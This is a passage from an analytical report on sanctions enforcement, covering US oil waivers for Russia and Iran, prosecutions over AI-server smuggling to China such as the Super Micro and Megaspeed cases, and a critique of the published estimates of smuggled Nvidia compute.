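But letting in more buyers also weakened the bargaining position of the few that had been buying all along. Indian and Chinese refiners lost their discount, and the money went to Russia instead. Vigil also argues that the waivers turned Russia and Iran into price-setters and left world prices higher than before. Some evidence supports this for Iran, whose sellers withdrew offers after Bessent hinted at relief because they expected higher prices later. But the closure of the strait is a much more likely cause of the general price rise,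 and prices would probably have risen at least as much without the waivers.

The Treasury's decision to attach no conditions on the money is harder to explain. An escrow account would have let importers buy the oil while restricting how Iran or Russia used the proceeds. Enforcing the price cap would have been less practical. With Brent above $100, Russia had little reason to sell to a new customer at the capped price when others would pay the market price, and the model by Johnson and colleagues predicts that Russia would hold oil back in a severe shortage. Escrow might have put off some sellers too, but the Treasury could have tried it on the first cargoes, when Iran and Russia had the most unsold oil at sea.

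### Demand, war, elections and diplomacy

The events of March are the clearest evidence that demand pressure weakens enforcement. The shortage did not come from the Russian oil trade, sanctions had been reducing Russian sales until then, and the first waiver followed the price jump within days. The Iranian waiver is even stronger evidence, because the government that issued it was at war with Iran and had clear military and diplomatic reasons to keep Iranian oil off the market. Three weeks later, its navy was blockading Iran's ports. It is hard to find a motive for the Iranian waiver other than the oil price.

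Trump's explanation in June supports the same reading, since he linked both the waiver and its end to the flow of oil. The second Iranian waiver does not fit this reading. It was the broadest of all, but the government issued it as part of a peace deal, when Brent was back to about $80. Counting it as a response to demand would overstate how strongly high prices loosen sanctions.

The October decisions are the hardest to interpret. US diesel prices were at a record high, and analysts quoted by Singh and Ward (2026), in *Trump waives key Russia-related sanctions, tariffs before they take effect*, thought the new measures could have raised oil prices further weeks before the midterm elections. The elections and the shortage are partly the same cause, because expensive fuel matters to a president partly through voters. But Trump was also becoming friendlier to Russia for reasons unrelated to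 oil. Berkowitz (2026), in *Trump waives new Russia sanctions in the "national interests"*, describes a week in which he eased pressure on Moscow in several ways, against the wishes of many in his own party. Republican candidates had to defend the diesel deal to voters who mostly regard Russia as an enemy, so the deal may not have helped them. The diesel licence expires on 7 April 2027, and if Trump renews it after diesel has become cheap again, the shortage will look like a less important reason for it.

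European governments faced the same world oil price but responded differently from the United States. The EU froze its price cap in July instead of letting it rise, Britain kept adding tankers to its sanctions list, and both kept their bans on Russian diesel in October. European governments feel more threatened by Russia than the United States does, and had less to gain from a deal with it. High prices gave every government a reason to loosen its sanctions, but only the United States did so on a large scale. US secondary sanctions had worried Russia's customers the most.

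## Court records and investigations of chip diversion

Most of what outsiders know about smuggled chips comes from American prosecutors and from journalists who have obtained contracts, invoices and customs data. Servers don't broadcast their positions as oil tankers do, and analysts can't compare what a country ships with what its customers receive, as they can for oil. Prosecutors still have to prove the accusations in an indictment unless the defendant pleads guilty. Few defendants in the chip cases have done so, and most of the large figures remain allegations.

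### The Super Micro case

The largest case involves Super Micro Computer, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Steven Chang, who managed the Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker they call a "fixer". Super Micro is not a defendant.

The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that Liaw and Chang had executives at a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, order servers as if for the company's own use. Prosecutors say that Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to Company-1, and that a shipping firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, although nobody involved had a licence to send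 them there.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that "most" of them went to China, according to a passage of the indictment quoted in *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by the research group Epoch AI. That suggests more than $1.25 billion worth, though news reports often treat the whole $2.5 billion as diverted. The prosecutors give a specific amount only for the weeks from late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China.

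The trade grew quickly. Company-1 spent $99.7 million with Super Micro in the financial year that ended in June 2024, which made it the eleventh-largest customer, as Gerut (2026) reports in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China*. At least $2.4 billion of its purchases must therefore have come in the following eighteen months. In the spring of 2025, the alleged diversion was about $170 million a week, seven times Company-1's average weekly purchases over the two years.

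Liaw's messages suggest that the rush was an attempt to beat new US restrictions on AI chip exports. The government had announced the restrictions in January 2025, and they were due to start on 13 May. Liaw allegedly wrote to an executive at Company-1, "Let us run fast before May 13!" If the messages are genuine, the four months' notice given to companies also gave smugglers time to act before the restrictions began.

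News of other arrests did not stop the orders. In March 2025 the same executive sent Liaw an article about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips and wrote, "I'm very concerned Wally." In August a broker sent Liaw a government press release about more arrests, and he replied with crying emojis. According to prosecutors, Liaw carried on both times. The people involved evidently knew they could go to prison, but they may have thought it unlikely.

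Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reports that Liaw denied the charges on 1 April. Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to court records cited by Freifeld (2026) in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that a plea agreement dated 12 November requires him to testify if prosecutors ask. Sun's plea is the best evidence that a conspiracy existed, but it does not establish how much equipment reached China or what Liaw did. Liaw is not due in court until May 2027.

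On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces the original. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) adds a defendant, Sam Shao, and alleges that the group diverted servers partly for Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and its customers. Prosecutors accuse Shao, a Chinese citizen, of coordinating purchases and shipments for Megaspeed. Shao and Chang are fugitives, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Charges Three Men Over Alleged $2.5 Billion Nvidia Server Diversion*.

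### Why the checks failed

As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance team became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. For an audit in late 2024, he allegedly arranged for Super Micro to send a "friendly" auditor.

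A stricter audit followed in August 2025. Prosecutors say that by then the real servers were in China, and Sun and Chang had filled warehouses with nonworking replicas, or "dummy" servers. Sun reported to Liaw that the audit had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. It is unclear how many of these were dummies. The compliance employee was allegedly away from the site during the audit, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for.

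Even an honest count would have shown only that the warehouses held the right number of boxes. Switching on a random sample would have exposed the replicas. Even if the servers had been real, finding them still in boxes should have raised a question. Black-market quotes reported in TweakTown's *$1 billion NVIDIA AI GPU black market smuggling ring unveiled by investigation* imply an ordinary price of up to about $325,000 for a server with the latest chips. At that price, 2,107 servers would cost almost $700 million, and a real cloud company would hurry to plug them in and rent them out.

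In December 2025 BIS sent an inspector of its own. Prosecutors say security cameras recorded Sun and another broker putting new labels and serial numbers on some of the same replicas the day before the visit. Sun then allegedly posed as an employee of Company-1's law firm and answered the inspector's questions. We do not know whether the inspector believed him. The Justice Department calls the alleged deception an attempt to pass the inspection, and it brought charges three months later. But the group evidently knew the inspection date in advance and had time to prepare.

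The statements that Company-1 would use the servers itself had the same weakness as the attestations under the oil price cap, because they came from people who profited from the sale. Here, some of them allegedly held senior positions at the seller. After an earlier smuggling case, the law firm Arnold & Porter advised companies to consider asking buyers for end-user certificates. A certificate may make it easier to prosecute a buyer who lies, but Super Micro's records already contained documents naming Company-1 as the end user.

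A seller's checks can work when its own managers are not helping the smugglers. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes a case against three men, Stanley Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy English, who allegedly tried to buy servers for China through fake customers in Thailand. In October 2023 English ordered 750 servers for $170 million, and 600 of them contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. A company's compliance controls stopped the sale, and a later order for 500 servers also failed. The men allegedly used false end-user certificates and a Southeast Asian front, much as in the Super Micro case. Two cases are not proof, but they suggest that compliance staff need the power to stop a shipment without a sales executive overruling them.

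A compliance programme is not enough to prevent diversion. In 2006 Super Micro pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran through a distributor in Dubai. It paid three American agencies a total of about $455,000 and set up an export-control programme. The sentencing memo called the fines "sufficient to deter other companies from committing similar crimes". Prosecutors did not charge Liaw or the other founders in that case. In the current case, Super Micro says the accused men broke its rules and deceived it. In August 2026 the company said its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

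Nvidia also carries out inspections, but they have not always kept chips out of China. A broker known as William arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company. The order was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit from Nvidia's staff, but Epoch AI lists its 2,400 chips among those allegedly smuggled.

### The Megaspeed discrepancy

Megaspeed was the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese games company, until 7Road sold it in 2023. According to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, the company had only $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, more than any other company in Southeast Asia.

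Malaysian and Indonesian customs data show that these imports contained at least 136,000 chips. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. That leaves some 50,000 chips, or more than a third of the imports, unexplained.

Megaspeed denies any illegal deliveries and says it follows American export controls. Nvidia says that it has inspected the company's data centres several times, that all the chips are there, and that it has found no evidence of diversion. Bloomberg did not find clear evidence of illegal shipments to China either.

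The gap could have innocent explanations. Some of the chips may have arrived after Nvidia made its list, or may have been in storage. A server could also appear twice in customs data if it entered Malaysia and later went on to Indonesia. Renting chips to Chinese customers would not explain the gap, because rented chips stay in the data centre. Megaspeed does rent capacity to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which American rules allowed.

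The new indictment does not charge Megaspeed itself, but it makes the innocent explanations less convincing. Nvidia's statement and the allegations could both be true. If Shao and the others sent servers to China without ever installing them at Megaspeed's sites, Nvidia could have found everything in order there. An inspector visiting a data centre can detect missing chips only by comparing the chips there with complete sales records.

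Megaspeed's ownership matters legally because a licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies took effect in November 2023. That month, a Singaporean businessman's shell company bought Megaspeed, and four days later Nvidia made Megaspeed an official partner. Nvidia says Megaspeed has no Chinese shareholders, but C4ADS (2026), a Washington research organisation that studies illicit trade, says its ultimate owners may have ties to China. The timing of the sale looks convenient, but does not establish why it happened.

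### Smaller cases

In December 2025 the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into a network that it accused of smuggling at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) reports that Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty, and that two other businessmen, Benlin Yuan and Tom Gong, faced charges. Members of the network allegedly relabelled the Nvidia chips with an invented brand and declared them as ordinary computer parts. Yuan allegedly helped organise sham inspections to mislead American officials.

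The $160 million figure probably includes chips that never reached China. Epoch AI's list of cases, which relies on the plea deal, shows only 1,776 Hao Global chips reaching the country. At $30,000 each, they would be worth about $53 million, or a third of the total. On the day of the announcement, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, so one of the chip models in the case was about to become legal to export with a licence.

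Prosecutors in Florida accused four people of using a fake property company in Tampa, Janford Realtor, to buy chips for China. The company had never completed a property deal. It allegedly sent 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025. Authorities stopped two later exports of more powerful chips: ten supercomputers containing H100s, and 50 separate H200s.

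In a Los Angeles case, the defendants allegedly labelled shipments as bound for Malaysia or Singapore. The paperwork looked valid, and exports to those countries did not require a US licence at the time, so no official had to approve the buyer before the goods left. The United States did not announce a licence requirement for either country until November 2026.

The owner of a California technology company was arrested around the start of October 2026. He is accused of helping to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. If prosecutors prove that amount, the case will be almost twice the size of Operation Gatekeeper.

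Asian governments have also brought cases. Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying about who would use servers that may have contained Nvidia chips, as Fortune (2025) reported. In Taiwan, prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people on 24 August 2026. They allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips entered China, or about 600 chips at eight per server. The case is much smaller than Super Micro's, but local prosecutors can reach people whom American prosecutors cannot, such as Chang, who lives in Taiwan.

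### How quickly the networks formed

The table covers the cases with the clearest dates. Apart from Sun's plea, the events in the four American cases are allegations.

| Case | Rule that created the incentive | First known order or shipment | Peak | First known official action | Charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng, Kelly and English | October 2022 chip rule | October 2023 (failed order) | No known deliveries | Arrests, March 2026 | March 2026 |
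| Super Micro | Chip rules of October 2022 and 2023 | Late 2023 or 2024 | Late April to mid-May 2025 | BIS inspection, December 2025 | March 2026 |
| Megaspeed | Chip rules of October 2022 and 2023 | Imports from 2023 | Unclear | US investigation, by December 2025 | December 2026, against Shao |
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | October 2022 chip rule | October 2024 | October 2024 to January 2025 | Two exports stopped, date unclear | November 2025 |
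| Resellers in China | H20 restriction, April 2025 | Active by mid-2024 | April to July 2025 | None known | None known |

Would-be smugglers organised quickly after the first chip rule. Zheng, Kelly and English allegedly began working together seven months later, in May 2023, and placed their $170 million order five months after that. The Super Micro scheme took longer to reach its peak, the rush of spring 2025. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) dates the scheme's start to about October 2023, a year and a half before the rush, while Freifeld dates it to about 2024, which makes the interval slightly shorter.

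The Super Micro dates describe one scheme, so they are not directly comparable with the ten months in which shadow tankers took over most of Russia's crude trade, a figure for a whole market. The chip that customers wanted also changed during the scheme. Part of the rush in 2025 came from demand for the B200, which Liaw was offering to Company-1 early that year, so the timing of the peak may reflect Nvidia's production schedule as much as the time it takes to build an evasion network.

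The authorities were slow by comparison. Prosecutors filed charges about ten months after the Super Micro peak and more than two years after English's failed order. The Tampa case was faster, with charges about thirteen months after the first shipment. In most of these cases, the chips were already gone by the time of the charges, so prosecutors could only punish people and perhaps disrupt later shipments.

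In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported the fastest flow, with Chinese buyers receiving over $1 billion worth of smuggled Nvidia chips in about three months after the United States restricted the H20 in April. The newspaper relied on dozens of sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals. Distributors in three Chinese provinces were selling the B200, H100 and H200, all more powerful than the H20. One distributor, Gate of the Era, accounted for almost $400 million. A server sold for about $489,000, a markup of at least 50%. A smuggler earning that markup, with no fine and handling costs of 10% of the goods' ordinary price, breaks even when authorities intercept about 27% of shipments.

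This network took longer than three months to build. In July 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* had already found more than 70 distributors advertising restricted chips online, and a month later the *New York Times* counted nearly 100 stores claiming to sell them. One vendor described an order of 2,000 chips. The H20 restriction added customers to an existing market, much as the rise in the price of Urals crude above $60 a barrel in July 2023 filled shadow tankers that Russia probably already had.

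We also do not know how much of the $1 billion the H20 restriction caused. There is no comparable figure for the three months before it. The B200 was also only just becoming widely available, and smugglers were rushing to beat the 13 May deadline. The best evidence that the restriction had an effect is that black-market demand seemed to fall when the United States lifted it in July. China then restricted H20 imports itself, and it is unclear whether smuggling recovered.

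The *Financial Times* figure may also overlap with the Super Micro case. Prosecutors say $510 million worth of servers were diverted that spring, which would have sold for about $765 million in China at a 50% markup. If the newspaper counted those same servers, one scheme supplied most of the black market. Otherwise, Chinese buyers received far more than $1 billion worth. The newspaper's account repeatedly mentions machines from Super Micro, but also from Dell and Asus, and Epoch AI could not determine the overlap.

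### What court records miss

Resellers rarely appear in American court records because selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so evidence about them tends to come from Chinese documents. Bloomberg found tax invoices showing that Sharetronic, a company that sells and rents AI servers, had sold about 300 servers with restricted chips to a subsidiary in Shenzhen for $92 million. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* notes that it was unclear how Sharetronic had obtained the servers.

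C4ADS found small deals that prosecutors might never pursue. In trade data, it identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. That is less than 3% of the value of what the Super Micro defendants allegedly diverted in about three weeks. Chinese universities and research institutes also bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, since it counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the records.

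Prosecutors also choose which cases to bring, and American prosecutors have good reason to prefer suspects the FBI can arrest. Liaw, Hsu, Kelly and English all lived or did business in the United States. A broker who buys servers in Taiwan and sells them through Malaysia may break American law and never come within reach of an American court. Americans are therefore probably involved in a smaller share of smuggling than court records suggest.

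Court records probably also overrepresent careless smugglers. The Super Micro and Thailand cases rely heavily on text messages. When Kelly drafted a sales pitch that mentioned buyers in China, Zheng told him to delete the references but added, "We just talk about it, no one can hold it as evidence against us." Smugglers who are more careful about what they write are harder to convict, and their methods may differ.

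The number of charges is a poor guide to how much smuggling is happening now. A defence lawyer told Gerut that most investigations take years, so the cases announced in 2026 mainly concern chips bought between 2023 and 2025. Congress has also given BIS more money for enforcement. Charges could therefore keep rising for several years even if smuggling is already falling.

The known total also depends on very few cases. Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions through 2025 adds up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for about nine-tenths of that. When Epoch AI compiled the list in April 2026, the two cases appeared to be separate. Prosecutors now say the cases are connected, so the total may count some of the same servers twice.

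## Statistical estimates of smuggled compute

To estimate the total, analysts have to guess how much smuggling has gone undetected. In April 2026 Epoch AI published the most detailed public attempt. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the computing power in the country. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

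Epoch AI estimated smuggled compute in two ways, one starting with chips that allegedly left legal supply chains and the other with the dealers who sell them inside China. The results should roughly agree because nearly every smuggled chip passes through both stages. Both calculations are Monte Carlo simulations, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain quantity from a plausible range and works out the total. The spread of these totals gives each estimate's range.

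### From known diversions to a total

The alleged diversions listed for 2024 and 2025 total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduces this total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then divides the result by the detection rate.

The detection rate has the largest effect on the result and the weakest evidence behind it. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 25%, influenced by estimates that authorities detect 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. Epoch AI expects chip smuggling to be easier to detect than some other illicit trades, because catching one repeat offender can reveal a long series of earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but tax authorities can estimate how much evasion they usually miss by auditing a random sample of taxpayers, and nobody has a comparable sample for chips.

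| Detection rate | 282,000 divided by the rate | After allowing for doubtful allegations | Smuggled share of China's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million | 56% |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 | 34% |
| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 | 18% |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 | 14% |

Dividing the list's total of 282,000 by 25% gives 1.1 million, about twice Epoch AI's median of 530,000 (with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million). Adjustments described in the model's notes account for most of the difference. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers went to China, and between none and all of the 50,000 chips missing from Megaspeed's sites. Taking the middle of both ranges cuts the total to about 191,000. A general discount for inaccurate reporting, with a median of 20%, cuts it to 153,000, and dividing that by 25% gives about 610,000.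 The remaining gap probably comes from the shapes of the distributions, since the median of a simulation can differ from the result of combining the middle values.

The third column of the table uses the same corrections. The last column assumes China has another 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories, which is roughly what Epoch AI's figures imply.

Epoch AI gives the 90% range for the detection rate as 10 to 80% in its main text but 10 to 60% in a footnote. The simulation probably used the footnote's range, because the median detection rate of 24.5% matches a lognormal distribution (one that is symmetric in ratios) with a range of 10 to 60%. A range of 10 to 80% would give a median of 28%. Epoch AI also says the true total is almost certainly above 300,000, but its diversion calculation, with a median of 530,000 and a lower end of 180,000, implies roughly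 a one-in-five chance that the total is below that.

After the 20% discount and the division by 25%, each alleged chip adds more than three chips to the estimate, so a single case can change it a lot. The estimate is about 430,000 H100-equivalents if none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China, and 790,000 if all of them did. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia has since said it identified "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses. But two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers, and the Department of Justice now alleges diversion on Megaspeed's behalf.

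Using one detection rate for every case is also questionable. A scheme worth billions of dollars involves more staff, warehouses and paperwork than a dealer's sale of a few dozen chips, so investigators are more likely to notice it. If investigators detect 80% of smuggling on the scale of the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases, which dominate the list, but only 10% of the rest, the estimated total falls from 610,000 to about 400,000.

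A later report suggests that the total is higher. Grunewald cites an article in *The Information* in which two people said a Megaspeed executive had helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia shipments, which moved about 240,000 banned chips into China, more than all the chips on Epoch AI's list. It is unclear how much these shipments overlap with Megaspeed's own purchases, and the claim rests on personal accounts rather than court documents. But if even half of them are new, investigators had missed a very large network when Epoch AI compiled its list.

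### Counting the resellers

Epoch AI's other calculation multiplies the number of resellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. The reseller counts come mainly from the newspaper investigations of 2024, which found between 70 and 100 sellers. But reporters spoke to only 25 of them for the *Wall Street Journal* and 11 for the *New York Times*. Epoch AI uses a 90% range of 38 to 150 sellers for 2024, and 20 to 200 for 2025, when journalists published fewer counts.

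Sales per reseller are even harder to estimate. Sellers have told reporters about quantities ranging from dozens of chips to orders for thousands. Epoch AI's 95% range is 204 to 12,000 chips per reseller a year. Epoch raises the upper limit for the months when the United States restricted the H20, to allow for dealers as large as Gate of the Era.

If this range is also symmetric in ratios, the median reseller sells about 1,600 chips a year, but a few large dealers raise the average to about 2,700. Seventy-five resellers would sell about 120,000 chips a year if each sold the median number, and about 200,000 if they sold 2,700 on average. A few large dealers therefore account for much of the trade, and reporters may not have met them.

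The simulation also requires an assumption about how closely resellers' sales are correlated. Treating them as independent would make the range too narrow, because high and low values would cancel out, while applying a single average to all resellers would make it too wide. Epoch AI therefore applies a common shock to the whole market each year and lets individual resellers vary around it.

Some buyers arrange their own smuggling without a reseller. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips (range 57 to 96%) pass through the resale market, and scales its estimate up to include the rest. The resulting median is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

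Reseller counts can also lead to overestimates. A chip that passes through two dealers appears in both dealers' sales, and several brokers may claim the same large order. Epoch AI does not describe a correction for this double counting.

### Where the 660,000 comes from

Epoch AI gives more weight to the diversion calculation because it relies more on indictments with specific quantities. Yet the combined median of 660,000 is closer to the reseller calculation's 700,000, because each round of the simulation averages a total from one calculation with a total from the other. Both calculations occasionally produce huge totals, and averaging lets them affect more rounds, which raises the median.

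If the simulation had picked one of the two totals at random in each round instead of averaging them, the median would have been nearer 600,000 and the range roughly 200,000 to 2 million. Averaging narrows the range because an overestimate in one total often offsets an underestimate in the other. The narrower range is justified only to the extent that the errors are independent. Both calculations rely partly on the same journalism and share five small cases as evidence, so 290,000 to 1.6 million is probably too narrow.

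### Earlier estimates and their common evidence

The first detailed estimate came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, who built the model, considered two routes. Shell companies could buy small batches from resellers in third countries and send them on. Smugglers could also set up real cloud companies abroad, order in bulk and divert some of the hardware.

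CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers who stated their stock claimed an average of 400 chips for loose cards and 1,200 for servers, which implied that around 100,000 H100s were on sale in December 2024. This is only weak support for the estimate of 140,000, which covers a whole year's imports rather than unsold stock. With buyers so eager, sellers are unlikely to have had most of a year's supply left in December. Some were probably advertising chips they hoped to obtain, or the same chips as other sellers. CNAS considers the data patchy and probably unreliable.

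Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, estimates that smugglers had brought in 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Zakaria took the CNAS figure for 2024, counted each chip as one H100-equivalent, and added 312,000 for 2025 from a similar simulation. He calculated the range of 193,500 to 1.35 million by adding the lower ends of the two years' ranges and then the upper ends, which makes it wider than a true 90% range unless the errors in both years go in the same direction.

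Epoch AI converted the earlier estimates into H100-equivalents. It counts the chips in the CNAS estimate as equivalent to only 103,000 H100s, because about a third of them were older A100s.

| Median estimate | Chips, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | H100-equivalents, 2024 | H100-equivalents, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS for 2024, ChinaTalk for 2025 | 136,000 | 216,000 | 103,000 | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 280,000 | 159,000 | 480,000 |

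The medians all fall within each other's ranges, but the estimates rely partly on the same evidence, so this agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. ChinaTalk has no estimate of its own for 2024. Epoch AI's reseller calculation uses CNAS's 2024 seller count and its usual range of sales per seller. For 2025, Epoch AI and ChinaTalk both rely on the Super Micro indictment and the *Financial Times* investigation. ChinaTalk's median for that year rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Super Micro news.

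All three groups also used the same few newspaper investigations from 2024. Their estimates are probably too high if the dealers in those articles exaggerated their sales, but may be too low if the biggest networks avoid reporters.

ChinaTalk offers a more independent check. Zakaria estimated that Chinese companies had 2.8 million H100-equivalents in total, including chips they rent abroad. A colleague, Nick Corvino, got almost the same number by working out how much compute Chinese AI models need. But this agreement is weak evidence of how many chips were smuggled, because smuggled chips make up only a sixth of Zakaria's total. Doubling the number of smuggled chips would raise the total to about 3.3 million, still well within the stated range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

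### The leakage share

Epoch AI's median implies a leakage share of about 35%, counting only smuggled chips inside China, and its range implies 19% to 57%. ChinaTalk's figures imply 25%, because it estimates less smuggling and a larger legal and domestic supply in China, almost 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Both shares exclude chips rented abroad. Grunewald includes them and estimates that restricted chips probably supply almost half of China's AI compute.

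The smuggled share also depends on what the chips are used for. H100-equivalents measure peak arithmetic speed, which matters most for training. The H20 is slow by this measure but moves data in and out of memory quickly, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at running finished models. China's 1.5 million H20s count as only about 224,000 H100-equivalents, so the leakage share overstates how much China relies on smuggled chips to run its models. CNAS's median estimates of the smuggled share of compute that China acquired in 2024 are 10% for training and 6% for running models.

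Huawei's processors may not achieve their advertised speed, which would make smuggled chips more important than their share suggests. But smuggled chips may also fall short of their specifications, because Nvidia would not service a large cluster of them.

### More chips and better chips

By Epoch AI's median estimates, about 1.7 times as many chips were smuggled in 2025 as in 2024, with about 3 times the total computing power. The average smuggled chip's computing power rose from 0.9 H100-equivalents to 1.7 because roughly half of the 2025 chips were new B200s and B300s. A B200 has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100.

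The number of chips measures smuggling activity better than total compute does, because a B200 server needs no more false papers than an H100 server. A network that smuggles the same number of chips every year will deliver more compute each time Nvidia releases a better chip, so the threefold increase in compute does not mean that enforcement became three times weaker. Companies outside China were also buying the new chips, so China caught up with them less than the threefold increase suggests.

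Even the smaller increase is uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% range is 66,000 to 440,000 chips for 2024 and 110,000 to 751,000 for 2025. Its inputs also don't show more resellers joining the trade. The geometric midpoint of its range for the number of resellers fell from about 75 to 63, so the increase has to come from larger sales per reseller and from the big diversion cases of 2025.

Epoch AI's quarterly figures cannot show how fast the networks grew either. The figure for smuggling is almost twice as high in the last quarter of 2024 as in the first, but only because Epoch AI divided the year's total among the quarters according to how many H100s Nvidia had produced one quarter earlier.

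### Later estimates from trade and supply data

Trade records provide evidence of smuggling that does not depend on prosecutions or dealers' accounts. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports these figures and considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. Smugglers have to hide the destination from Malaysian officials, but they have less reason to deceive Chinese customs because selling restricted chips is legal in China.

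In the Super Micro case, Epoch AI counts $2.5 billion of servers as about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At that price, the Malaysian gap would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents, so one country would account for more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median total. This makes a total far below 290,000 harder to believe but does little to constrain the upper end.

SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks the chip industry, gives a much higher figure. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) write that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this into as many as 1.5 million chips, which assumes one kilowatt per chip. If each chip needs two kilowatts, including the rest of the server and the cooling, the number is 750,000. Epoch AI's median estimate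 is 466,000 chips by the end of 2025, and the SemiAnalysis figure dates from almost a year later, so the two may be compatible. But SemiAnalysis sells the model behind its figure, and outsiders cannot easily check it.

The firm published some of its trade evidence in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), which estimates that at least $11 billion worth of suspicious servers reached China in 2026. China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records to China. That ratio is weak evidence of smuggling by itself, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it ships the server. A Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia therefore creates a mismatch even if the sale is legal. The customs category also includes ordinary servers.

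Their better evidence is that servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines. Some may have contained H200s that Nvidia sold under licence. But Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 of those had entered mainland China by November, enough for 5,000 servers worth about $2 billion at $400,000 each.

At the same price and eight chips per server, $11 billion would buy about 220,000 chips. That is fewer than Epoch AI's median of 280,000 for 2025, so this evidence does not establish that smuggling grew in 2026. The evidence covers only part of the trade, however, and Nanos and colleagues believe the largest source is re-exports from the United States.

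### Nvidia's position

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, insisted for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling, as Grunewald recounts. By October 2026 the company was calling smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

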